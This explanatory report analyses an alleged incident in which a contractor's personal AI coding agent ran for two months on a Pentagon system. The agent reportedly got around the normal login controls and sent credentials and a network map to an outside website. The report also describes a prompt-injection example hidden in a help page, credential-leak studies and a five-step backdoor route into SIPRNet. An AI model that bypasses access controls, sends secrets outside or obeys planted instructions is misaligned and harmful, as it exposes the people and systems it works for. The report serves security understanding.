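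Nobody has publicly established whether the website kept what it received. WIRED's source reportedly didn't know, and Antipov also describes this as unknown. Some websites discard a request once they have answered it, while others save everything to the user's account. Even services not designed to store requests often log them for troubleshooting, so a copy could easily have survived for a while.

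A source told WIRED that if the third-party software was compromised, "there could be somebody out there" able to log in unnoticed. None of the outlets reports that anyone did compromise it. The website's own staff might also have been able to read the data, which would be much less alarming than a compromise.

Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED hasn't said whether anyone misused the data. 凤凰网, Antipov and Cyberpresso say there is no evidence of hackers entering classified systems. That is only partly reassuring, because the credentials belonged to a system on an unclassified network, where an intruder would have used them first. No outlet reports an intrusion there either, but the Pentagon doesn't discuss the state of its networks, so the public might not have heard about one.

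### How an agent can leak secrets by accident

Claude Code sends files and command outputs to its model's context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. A password in this text usually stays there for the rest of the session, and the model can copy it into a later command. Settings files, which contain the details a program needs to connect to other services, can also include passwords.

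A password leaks when a call to an outside service includes it. A developer at a public library might ask an agent to find out why the catalogue program won't start, and then to draw a diagram of the library's computers for the staff handbook.

1. The agent runs the catalogue program, which fails and prints a long error message. The message includes the program's settings, and the database password is among them.
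2. The whole message goes into the agent's working text.
3. The agent pastes the message into an online troubleshooting service and gets back a correct explanation of the fault.
4. For the diagram, the agent lists the library's servers and sends the list to a website that turns text into drawings.

The troubleshooting service now has the library's password, and the drawing website has a small network map. Nobody attacked the library, and both websites worked as intended. The developer got a working catalogue and a diagram, and may never learn what information the websites received.

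A good model will often recognize a password and leave it out of a request. But the agent can still leak one accidentally by running a script that uploads a whole file, because the model may never have read the password in it. The user can also cause a leak by typing a password into the settings of a tool that passes it on.

### How prompt injection differs

In a prompt injection, an attacker tricks the agent into sending the data. In the library example, suppose the agent opens a help page about the catalogue software, where a stranger has hidden an instruction for AI agents to copy their settings into a feedback form. If the model mistakes that instruction for part of its task, the agent fills in the form and the stranger reads the password, while the developer sees a helpful summary of the page.

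The cause of the alleged transfer matters a great deal because it affects who ends up with the data. The library loses the same password in both cases. After the accident, a company has the password without having asked for it and may never look at it. After the injection, somebody who wanted the password has it, so the first and third questions get the same answer at once, and the password is much more likely to be used.

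The reports do not establish whether an accident or prompt injection occurred, or neither. Cyberpresso states that attackers may not have exploited the website's flaw. 凤凰网 reports that the trouble arose while the agent was connecting to outside tools. This fits an accident well, since connecting to a tool often involves giving it a login. It also fits prompt injection, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text a tool returns.

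The data's destination slightly favours an accident over an attack. According to WIRED, the data went to the website itself, whereas attackers who exploit a flaw in somebody else's website would usually send stolen data somewhere they control. But an attacker who had taken over the website could have collected the data there.

Somebody could also have written an add-on tool to steal credentials, which would need neither an accident nor hidden instructions.

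### What the NIST warning covers

It is unclear from the retellings where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) flagged the website as high risk. The most likely place is its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of known security flaws. An entry typically describes a flaw, lists the affected products and gives a severity score. If WIRED meant an NVD entry, "high risk website" loosely describes a high-severity flaw in software that the website offers.

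The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and run from 0 to 10. NVD uses these ranges for the two most recent generations of the system, versions 3 and 4:

| Rating | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 |

Version 2 had no "critical" rating, so "high" covered everything from 7.0 to 10.0. It is unclear which version applied to the website's flaw.

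The basic score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with how much damage that could do. Take an invented flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a program's secrets, without a password and without any action by a user, but doesn't let them change anything. Version 3.1 assigns a number to each of these facts:

- **Ease of attack:** 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The four smaller numbers stand for an attack over the internet, low complexity, no password and no action by a user.
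- **Damage:** 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, where 0.56 stands for a complete loss of secrecy.

The sum is 7.48, which the system rounds up to 7.5, or "high". If the attack worked only after a user clicked something, the last number in the first line would fall to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, or "medium".

None of these inputs depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so the score stays the same even after attackers use it. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, from the guide Risk Based Prioritization, reports that more than half of all catalogued flaws rate as high or critical, while attackers have exploited only about 5 percent. It quotes a warning from FIRST, which maintains the system, that basic scores "should not be used alone to assess risk".

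OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates a flaw in Claude Code "high" and lists version 1.0.4 as the fix. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* explains that Claude Code's list of commands considered safe to run without asking was too broad, so it could read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's approval. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get their own text into the model's context. The rating is a reason to install the update, but it isn't evidence that anyone stole anything.

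The NIST warning makes it more plausible that an attacker could have used the outside website against a coding agent, but it has no bearing on whether this agent sent anything. Bot Mutiny and Constantin both use the word "could" when describing the flaw. NIST might also have published its warning after the agent's two months on the network, or the website's operator might have fixed the flaw before that period began.

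### How often coding agents expose credentials

The most detailed evidence on comparable leaks is about skills, add-ons that combine written instructions for an agent with scripts for it to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace that listed about ten times as many. They searched the text and code for signs of risky credential handling and identified 3,156 candidates.

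The researchers then ran each candidate with Claude Code on an isolated system. They planted fake credentials, each with a unique marker to trace a leak to the skill that caused it. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material it processed. Finally, three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They cleared 907, mostly because the skill had declared that it would send the credentials and needed to do so.

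That left 520 skills that leaked credentials, or 3.1 percent of the sample. The reviewers attributed 437 of these to careless developers and 83 to malicious ones. One of the malicious skills offered weather forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an attacker.

The careless group is the more useful comparison. Of those 437 skills, 237 leaked under hostile instructions but in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The other 200, just over 1 percent of the whole sample, leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs, with no attacker involved. These numbers need some caution because the paper also counts 466 skills as leaking during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 237.

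Of the 1,371 problems in the careless group, 1,007 arose because developers had left in lines of code that printed credentials to the screen for testing. The agent's program then added the printed text to the model's context window. Chen and colleagues count this as a leak even if the credential went no further. Only 68 of the 520 skills sent credentials to an attacker's server. So the study is strong evidence that credentials get into an agent's context window, as in the first two steps of the library example, but weaker evidence about how often an agent then passes them to an innocent outside website.

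A second case involves one of Claude Code's own settings files. When the agent asks permission to run a command and the user chooses "allow always", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, so that it needn't ask again. The AI security company Lakera looked for these files in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. According to Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the file, and 33 of the files (about one in thirteen), spread over 30 packages, contained credentials.

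The developers presumably didn't know they were publishing their passwords, and no attacker had tricked them. The case shows how credentials can build up in a file that the user never opens, but the developers published the packages themselves, so it isn't an example of an agent sending data to a website on its own.

GitGuardian (2026) found secrets such as passwords in about 3.2 percent of the public code changes that developers made with Claude Code in 2025, roughly twice the rate for all public code changes on GitHub. The company acknowledges that this may partly reflect human mistakes, since inexperienced developers can ignore a tool's warnings or tell it to include a password. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agent doubled the risk for any given developer. GitGuardian also sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking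 large.

In a finding closer to the alleged incident, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. GitGuardian partly blames the tools' instructions, which often recommend putting credentials directly in the file. A contractor who followed such instructions would have put a working login where an outside tool could read it.

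In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) demonstrated flaws that could let an attacker use a malicious project to make Claude Code run commands and hand over the user's Anthropic access keys.

The alleged transfer is therefore quite plausible, but that doesn't prove it happened. The percentages can't be turned into a probability for this case because they describe public code and add-ons from an open marketplace, while the contractor worked in a restricted government environment with a setup that nobody has described. The Pentagon's controls on outgoing internet traffic may have blocked some transfers that would succeed elsewhere. Someone who knows that agents often leak passwords could also conclude too quickly that this one did, after seeing that it contacted a website with a bad reputation.

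### The records that would show a transfer

Several organisations probably hold, or once held, records that bear on the four questions.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outgoing traffic logs | The Pentagon, and perhaps Accenture for any servers it managed | Whether a machine contacted the website, when, and how much it sent |
| The agent's saved session | Whoever has the machine it ran on: the contractor, Accenture or the Pentagon | Which commands the agent ran and what text it passed to outside tools |
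| Account records | Anthropic | What text reached the model and which actions the model requested |
| The website's own logs | The website's operator | Whether the data arrived, whether the site kept it and who else opened it |
| Sign-in records | The Pentagon office or company that runs the shared system | Whether anyone else used the contractor's login |

Traffic logs offer the easiest way to disprove the claim. If complete logs show no connection from the coding environment to the website, the agent didn't send the data there directly. Proving the claim from logs is harder because most web traffic is encrypted. Unless the Pentagon decrypts it for inspection, a log shows the destination and the amount of data but not the content. The amount doesn't help much, because a password is a few dozen characters and would fit in almost any request.

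The session transcript is probably the best single record of what the agent sent. Claude Code normally saves one on the machine where it runs, including the commands and their output. An investigator could search the transcript for the contractor's password and see whether it appears in a request to the website. But Claude Code deletes old transcripts by default, and the user can delete them sooner, so a transcript might not have survived until somebody discovered the agent.

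Anthropic's records could fill that gap if the company still has them. However, if the agent ran a script that uploaded a file, the records would probably include the command that started the script but might not include the file's contents. Investigators would then need a copy of the file as it was when it was uploaded.

Only the website's operator is likely to know whether the site kept the data. Accenture can ask the operator for its logs but can't compel it to hand them over. Federal investigators could seek a court order if the operator is subject to US jurisdiction. Even a cooperative operator might have deleted the logs, and an intruder who had taken over the site could have altered them.

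Sign-in records are the best evidence on whether anyone used the credentials, but they would be hard to interpret. The agent was reportedly working under the contractor's login, so the records might already include activity at odd hours and at a speed no person could match, and an intruder with the same login could blend in. Investigators would need to look for sign-ins from unfamiliar internet addresses or attempts to use the login after the contractor's account was disconnected.

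## How much harm the alleged transfer could do

If the agent did send the credentials and the map to the outside website, the harm would depend mainly on who read them and how long they stayed useful. It could range from the work of changing a few passwords to a foreign intelligence service using the credentials and map to plant code that later reached a secret network.

### The source's warning

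An anonymous person aware of the incident told WIRED, "It puts all the data that's in there at risk," according to Bot Mutiny. The source warned that a stranger could log in unnoticed if someone had compromised the third-party software, and added, "It's 100 percent a national security threat and could cause irreparable harm."

In its full context, "100 percent" most naturally refers to the stranger who might log in, so it depends on someone having compromised the website's software. Cyberpresso quotes the phrase without that condition, which makes it sound like a judgment of the whole incident. The source was also using the number to express how sure they were that the situation was dangerous, not how likely harm was.

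The worry about an unnoticed login is reasonable, but "irreparable" is too strong a word for a leaked password, which its owner can quickly change. The word fits documents better, because nobody can take back a copy that a spy has made.

The source complained about the timing, during the conflict with Iran, which would make a leak more harmful. A country in conflict with the United States has more reason to look for a way into Pentagon networks and more use for what it finds there. This isn't evidence that Iran knew about the alleged leak. It is also unclear whether the agent's two months on the network overlapped with the conflict.

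### What a map is worth to an attacker

WIRED's two named experts, Matt Triner and Jake Williams, judged the scenario the magazine described to them, and neither confirmed that it had happened.

Triner said a map could "help an attacker understand where the crown jewels are". Antipov explains that a network diagram reveals the links between systems, which helps an attacker choose targets. An intruder in an unfamiliar network usually starts on an unimportant machine and has to explore, for example by contacting every nearby address to see which ones respond. This takes time and creates unusual traffic that defenders watch for. With a map, the intruder can go straight to the server that stores backups or manages everyone's logins.

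An attacker with a map of the network would still need a login or a software flaw to get in. The agent reportedly sent credentials along with the map, and the two together are more dangerous than either alone. How much the map would help depends on what it covered. A list of the dozen servers around one coding environment would save an intruder perhaps an hour.

Hackers have taken the same two kinds of data from the US military before. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025) describes a Department of Homeland Security memo about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. The group had access to one state's Army National Guard network from March to December 2024 and took administrator credentials and network diagrams. The department warned that these could help the group break into Guard units elsewhere, because the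 stolen data covered connections with every other state.

Some evidence also suggests that Salt Typhoon reuses what it steals. In 2023 and 2024 the group took 1,462 network configuration files from about 70 government and infrastructure bodies, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked US National Guard*. These files record how a network's equipment is set up, so they contain much of what a network map would show. The group later used at least one stolen file to exploit a weakness in another government agency's network, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* (2025).

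Investigators can rarely tell which stolen file helped with which break-in, so one known case out of 1,462 files doesn't show how often stolen files help with break-ins. The comparison with the Accenture story is also loose, because Salt Typhoon went looking for this material and knew how to use it, whereas the agent reportedly sent its data to a website where no one has said a hostile reader was waiting.

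### How unclassified pieces can add up to a secret

Williams's first concern was aggregation, meaning that pieces of unclassified information can together reveal something that ought to be classified. In an example from his comments reported by 凤凰网, the location of a store of hazardous material and a report on the weaknesses of such buildings may each be unclassified, but someone with both documents knows where to go and how to get in.

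US rules have long allowed officials to classify a compilation for this reason, even when each item in it is unclassified. Such combinations are hard to notice in time, because officials normally review documents one by one and a system with 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs.

The credentials and the map don't contain the documents, so an attacker would have to log in and copy them. The contractor's login would also need access to the right files. The source's phrase "all the data that's in there" would be accurate only if the login could open everything, which is possible with administrative access but not certain. Many organisations let administrators run a server without being able to read every document on it.

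A breach in November 2026 gives some idea of what an unclassified intelligence system can reveal. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, reported that hackers had got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public and commercial information. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said the breach would be valuable to an adversary because analysts' searches would show the agencies' priorities and blind spots. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited. The article does not connect the breach with Accenture, and the two systems may have little in common beyond being unclassified and serving more than one agency.

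### How a backdoor could reach a secret network

Williams also described a way for an attacker to reach SIPRNet or JWICS, the secret and top-secret networks, without connecting to them. Developers often test tools and code on NIPRNet before staff move them to the classified networks, according to Cyberpresso. A backdoor is a function that somebody has hidden in a program, often to give themselves access later. The attack would go like this:

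1. The attacker obtains the contractor's credentials from the website.
2. The attacker logs in to the coding environment on NIPRNet.
3. The attacker adds a few lines to a tool that is due to move to SIPRNet. The lines do nothing until they detect that they are running there, perhaps by looking for a server name that exists only on that network.
4. The tool works normally in testing, and neither the automated checks nor a human reviewer catches the extra lines.
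5. Staff copy the approved tool to SIPRNet, where the hidden lines start to run.

Williams told WIRED that "the code could operate completely normally in NIPR and do something malicious" on SIPRNet. He called this "100 percent possible" but did not estimate how likely it was.

Williams's doubts about the fourth step concern static application security testing, which the government uses to scan code, without running it, for patterns that resemble known mistakes. A typical mistake is to pass whatever a user types straight to a database, which lets the user send it commands. According to 凤凰网, Williams said such testing won't necessarily recognise a deliberate backdoor as a flaw. For instance, a line that gives administrator rights to one username can look just like an ordinary permission rule.

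A reviewer might ask who that user is, but 凤凰网 says AI writes code much faster than people do, which puts reviewers under more pressure. The agent had reportedly been saving code under the contractor's name for two months, so a few more lines from the same account might not have stood out.

Williams also warned that automated checks can miss logic errors in generated code. That risk would exist even if no data left the network, because it comes from letting an agent write the code.

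The backdoor route would do the most damage, but it is also the least likely because all five steps have to succeed. As an illustration, if each step had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the attack would work about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). The real chances are unknown and depend heavily on the attacker. A skilled intelligence service that had managed the first two steps would probably have a better than even chance at the third, while a petty criminal might never realise what the login was for.

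SIPRNet has no internet connection, so an attacker with a backdoor there would struggle to get documents out. The attacker could still use it to delete or alter records, or to make a tool fail when it's needed. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems weren't connected to the internet.

### Iranian hackers in a Navy network

An attack on the US Navy in 2013 shows how much trouble intruders can cause without reaching anything classified. Iranian hackers embedded themselves in the unclassified part of the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, and that August the Navy launched Operation Rolling Tide to drive them out, according to FCW's *Revisiting the Navy’s blueprint for cyber operations* (2015). The Navy has acknowledged the hack and the "significant Navy-wide effort to close vulnerabilities" that followed.

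The network had 800,000 users at 2,500 locations. The Washington Times (2014), citing a Wall Street Journal report, quoted a senior official who called the attack "a real big deal" and another who said the Navy took up to four months to remove the intruders. FCW reported that Vice Admiral Jan Tighe, who led the Navy's cyber command, later told Congress that the operation had exposed gaps in the Navy's defences.

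The known losses were smaller than the clean-up. Officials said they had no evidence that the hackers got beyond the intranet or opened classified documents, and one said the hackers stole no data, according to HackRead's *Hacking of US Navy Computers by Iranian Hackers*. Officials had an interest in saying so, and a lack of evidence of theft can be due to missing logs. Still, the case suggests that an intrusion into an unclassified network can be expensive and embarrassing even when classified systems aren't breached.

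The Navy was dealing with intruders across a very large network, while the Accenture story involves one person's login to one system and no known intruder. The Navy case is therefore closer to a bad outcome than to a typical one. The Navy case does make the source's remark about Iran less far-fetched, since Iranian hackers had already shown the interest and the ability.

### Reasons to think the danger was smaller

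If the agent accidentally sent the data to an ordinary website, quite possibly nobody hostile ever saw it. Several other facts and possibilities also suggest limited harm, though some are much better established than others.

The system was unclassified, which is among the least disputed details in the coverage, so a thief with the contractor's login could not simply have opened classified files. But the contents could still do harm. Cyberpresso's list of what controlled unclassified information (CUI) can cover includes the exact location and quantity of radioactive material.

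Nobody has reported an intrusion, although the Pentagon might not disclose one. WIRED's sources, who were alarmed enough to talk to a reporter, described only a hypothetical intruder. They would almost certainly have mentioned a real one if they had known of it, but they may not have known, particularly if they had no access to the sign-in records.

A leaked password stops working once its owner changes it. This is the standard first response to a leak, so somebody probably did it after discovering the agent, though the coverage doesn't confirm it. But if the agent sent the credentials early in its run, they could have worked for most of two months. An intruder with administrative rights could have used that time to create a second account, which would still work after the contractor's password was changed. A new password also wouldn't make the map out of date, because rearranging a network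 takes far longer.

A stolen password is also not enough to get past a login page that requires the Pentagon's usual smart card or another second factor, such as a code from a phone. It is unclear whether that protection applied here. The agent reportedly got around the normal login controls, so there was apparently at least one way in without a card.

If that access worked only from machines already on NIPRNet, or if the agent was using a temporary login that expired after a few hours, a stranger who later found the credentials on the website could probably have done nothing with them. A long-lasting access key to a cloud account would be much worse, because such keys often work from anywhere on the internet and don't require a card.

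## Whether Claude was allowed and whether the incident had to be reported

Accenture says it met all its legal and contractual obligations. The duty to report is probably a better test of that claim than the Pentagon's ban on Claude, which most coverage has focused on. It is not known whether the incident happened before or after the ban, and a personal AI account would very likely have been off limits anyway. The duty to report, however, depends on who operated the system.

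### How the Pentagon came to ban Claude

The ban grew out of a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

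On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth threatened a series of punishments, and Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic was notified the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which set the deadline at 2 September.

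The Pentagon itself seems to have needed longer. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the move away from Claude on classified systems was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So Claude was running on some Pentagon systems, with official approval, for much of 2026. The alleged incident differs from that approved use because it involved a personal account.

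The ban's reach beyond the Pentagon was unclear at first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the notice covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, while Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers. Even Amodei's narrow reading covers the work of the contractor in WIRED's story, who was reportedly writing code for a Pentagon system, but it excludes Accenture's use of Claude for commercial clients.

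### Two designations and two court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is a section of the US military code about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, a federal court in Northern California set aside the designation made under that law.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read the act as covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even without a bad motive. Judge Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

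Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the argument that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

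Judge Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-executive rulings. Three cases are a small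 sample, and a rehearing would not by itself lift the ban.

These arguments are about whether Anthropic deserved the label. A contractor generally has to follow an exclusion while it is in force, even if a court later strikes it down.

### Whether the ban covered the two months

WIRED's sources placed the incident "earlier this year", which allows for very different answers. The table tries three invented two-month runs.

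| Possible run | Position of the ban | Did the ban apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January to 1 March | The run ends two days before Hegseth's determination | Probably not |
| 15 February to 15 April | The run starts 16 days before the determination and continues into the 180-day removal period | Arguable |
| 10 July to 10 September | The whole run follows the determination, and the last eight days follow the removal deadline | Almost certainly |

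The contractor could argue, for the run starting in February, that the Pentagon had allowed until September to stop using Claude. That argument is stronger for a product the Pentagon had installed and needed time to replace than for a personal account it had presumably never approved. The date the Pentagon told Accenture to stop would also matter, since a contractor usually learns of such a change from the official who manages its contract. The coverage doesn't give that date.

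The California ruling came during the July run but would not have helped the contractor, because the designation under the 2018 act remained in force. Michael told the September conference that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because the D.C. Circuit had not suspended that designation.

A source's complaint of a "cavalier attitude" during the conflict with Iran, which began on 28 February, slightly favours the later dates. If the source meant the attitude of staff when they discovered the agent, they discovered it after that date, which is hard to reconcile with the January run. But the source may have been thinking of the time of the interview.

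The Associated Press reported the designation in early March, so the June date for the ban in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) is a mistake. That date would put the whole February run before the ban. It may come from confusion with Hegseth's refusal on 3 June to reconsider.

### Whether any personal AI account was allowed

If the contractor had used a personal account with a different AI company, or had used Claude in January, the ban would not have applied, but other contract terms still would have.

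One is a standard clause on releasing information, which the Pentagon uses when a contractor will handle sensitive unclassified material. The current text is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that replaces part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules. The clause bars a company from releasing unclassified information about its contract to outsiders without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The company must ask at least ten business days in advance. The exceptions, for information that is already public and for some basic research, don't cover an internal network map.

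It is debatable whether the text that a coding agent sends to its provider counts as a "release", since companies routinely use outside email and storage services. But it would be hard to call an employee's personal account part of the company's own organisation. The same clause may help explain why Accenture told WIRED so little.

A second rule covers outside cloud services that handle protected defense information for a contractor's own systems. The contractor must ensure that the provider meets security standards equivalent to the "moderate" level of FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting cloud services. The provider must also comply with the Pentagon's terms on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. An AI company may sell a government version of its product that qualifies, but Accenture could hardly hold the company to these requirements through an account that an employee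 had opened under the terms offered to the public.

If the Pentagon ran the system, its own rules on approved software would apply instead. Those rules are very unlikely to allow a personal AI account with an administrator's login. Little besides a written exception would make the alleged setup lawful, and none of the coverage mentions one.

The Pentagon had approved AI tools on its GenAI.mil platform, but they were less capable. An unnamed US official told Vincent that outside programs couldn't connect to GenAI.mil and that the official couldn't build agents on it. The official paid for Claude at home and reported doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, but it helps explain why someone might be tempted to use a personal account. Access to agent-building tools may have varied, since a photo caption in the same article describes a July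 training session for sailors on building AI agents.

None of this shows that Accenture broke its contract, since a company can meet its own duties even when an employee breaks a rule.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The main reporting rule for defense contractors is a contract clause known as DFARS 252.204-7012, after the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement. Its official text is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The Pentagon issued a revised version in June 2026, but the definitions relevant here are the same in both:

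- **Cyber incident:** something done over a computer network that leads to a compromise, or that harms or could harm a system or the information in it.
- **Compromise:** either the "disclosure of information to unauthorized persons" or a breach of a system's security policy in which a disclosure, change, loss or unauthorised copying of information "may have occurred". Accidents count as well as deliberate acts.
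- **Covered contractor information system:** an unclassified system that is "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" and handles covered defense information. That information consists mostly of controlled unclassified information (CUI) connected with the contract.

A company that discovers a cyber incident affecting such a system or the protected information in it must look for evidence of compromise. It must also "rapidly report" the incident, meaning within 72 hours of discovery, through a Pentagon web portal.

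If the agent sent the contractor's password to an outside website, that would easily fit the definition of a compromise. But the definitions don't require proof of the transfer, only a breach of the system's security policy that may have let information out. If the contractor gave a working login to an agent in a personal account, and the agent then got around the normal login controls, somebody very likely breached that policy, and information may have got out as a result.

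The transfer to the website is the least certain part of WIRED's account, but whether it happened matters much less for the duty to report than for assessing the harm. An investigator who found no evidence of a transfer would still have to explain why a disclosure could not have happened.

### The June 2026 document that WIRED cited

According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED cited a different text for the 72-hour limit, a June 2026 Federal Register document on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules for the whole government.

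That document was almost certainly a proposal published on 23 June. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, describes that day's FAR documents as four proposed rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment*, calls the part on CUI a "revised proposed rule", with comments due by 23 July. Mayer Brown, another law firm, notes in *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) that the proposal had no timeline for taking effect. It therefore created no duty for Accenture when it was published, let alone for an incident in the spring.

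WIRED's 72-hour figure is still correct for defense contracts because the Pentagon's clause already set that limit. The officials who drafted the proposal had suggested eight hours in an earlier version, then chose 72 partly to match the Pentagon's clause.

The proposal would, however, define incidents more narrowly than the existing clause. A "CUI incident" would mean an actual unauthorised disclosure, improper change or destruction of CUI, or unauthorised access to the system that holds it. The proposal drops "suspected" incidents and excludes careless handling that leads to none of these. That wording would help Accenture, which could say that nobody had shown a disclosure, but the company would still have to explain why an agent using a personal account was not unauthorised access.

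Mayer Brown also reports that the Pentagon suspended part of its cybersecurity certification programme on 13 July. The suspension removed a planned requirement for many contractors to have outside assessors check their security, but it left the reporting clause in effect.

### Which rule covers a government-owned system

The Pentagon's reporting clause covers only systems that a contractor owns or that are operated "by or for" one. This helps Accenture, because WIRED's sources describe a centralised Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use.

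If Pentagon staff ran that system for the Pentagon, it probably wasn't a covered contractor information system. In that case, an incident that affected only that system would not trigger this clause's 72-hour reporting duty. The duty might still apply because of the contractor's laptop, if the laptop belonged to Accenture and held protected information that the agent could read.

If Accenture operated the system on the Pentagon's behalf, the clause would very likely apply, because it has a separate paragraph on the security of contractor systems that are part of a service "operated on behalf of the Government". "A Pentagon system" could mean one that Accenture runs for the Pentagon or one that the Pentagon runs itself.

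A third possibility is that the Pentagon was buying cloud services from Accenture. In that case, a different clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, would require the provider to report incidents in those services, according to PRIA's *DoD Urges Quick Cyber Incident Reports from Defense Contractors*. The agent reportedly started cloud servers, but the Pentagon may have been renting those from another company.

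The 72-hour clause also leaves all other reporting duties in place. A contract for work inside a government system normally has its own security terms, and users typically agree to tell the system's security office about a lost or exposed password, since the people who run the system need to know which password to cancel. Even if Accenture is right that the main clause didn't apply, the company probably still had to tell someone in the government, perhaps in less than 72 hours.

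### How the 72-hour clock works

The reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, not when the incident begins. If a contractor connects a personal AI account to a covered system on Monday 1 June and a colleague finds it at 4 p.m. on Friday 31 July, the period starts at 4 p.m. on 31 July.

1. From 1 June to 31 July the agent runs for 60 days. No reporting deadline passes, because the company doesn't know about it.
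2. At 4 p.m. on 31 July the clock starts. The limit is in hours, so the weekend counts.
3. At 4 p.m. on Monday 3 August the report is due.
4. If the company files on time, it must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, until 1 November, in case the Pentagon wants to examine them.

A company could therefore have an unapproved agent on a network for two months and still report on time. The two months may suggest poor monitoring, but they aren't evidence of late reporting.

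The clause doesn't define "discovery", which is harder to date than the example suggests. The person who connected the account knew about it on 1 June. Courts often treat what an employee learns at work as known to the employer, so a strict official could argue that the reporting period began then. Accenture would presumably answer that the contractor didn't realise there was an incident.

It would be risky for a company to wait until its investigators have confirmed that data left the network, because the clause covers potential harm and disclosures that "may have occurred". If they found the evidence on 12 August, the company could try to count from that day, which would make the report due on 15 August. Three days is seldom enough for a full investigation, so an early report will often be incomplete.

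### How both claims could be true

The sources' claim that Accenture did not report the matter at first can be reconciled in several ways with Accenture's claim of full compliance.

"Initially" may mean only that Accenture hesitated before reporting. If staff dismissed the problem on a Friday and a manager overruled them on Sunday, the sources could be right about the delay and Accenture could still have met the 72-hour limit. There would then have to be a report dated within three days of discovery, which Accenture or the Pentagon could easily identify because the portal automatically numbers each report. A report filed weeks later would also fit the sources' account, but it would not fully comply with the clause, if the clause applied.

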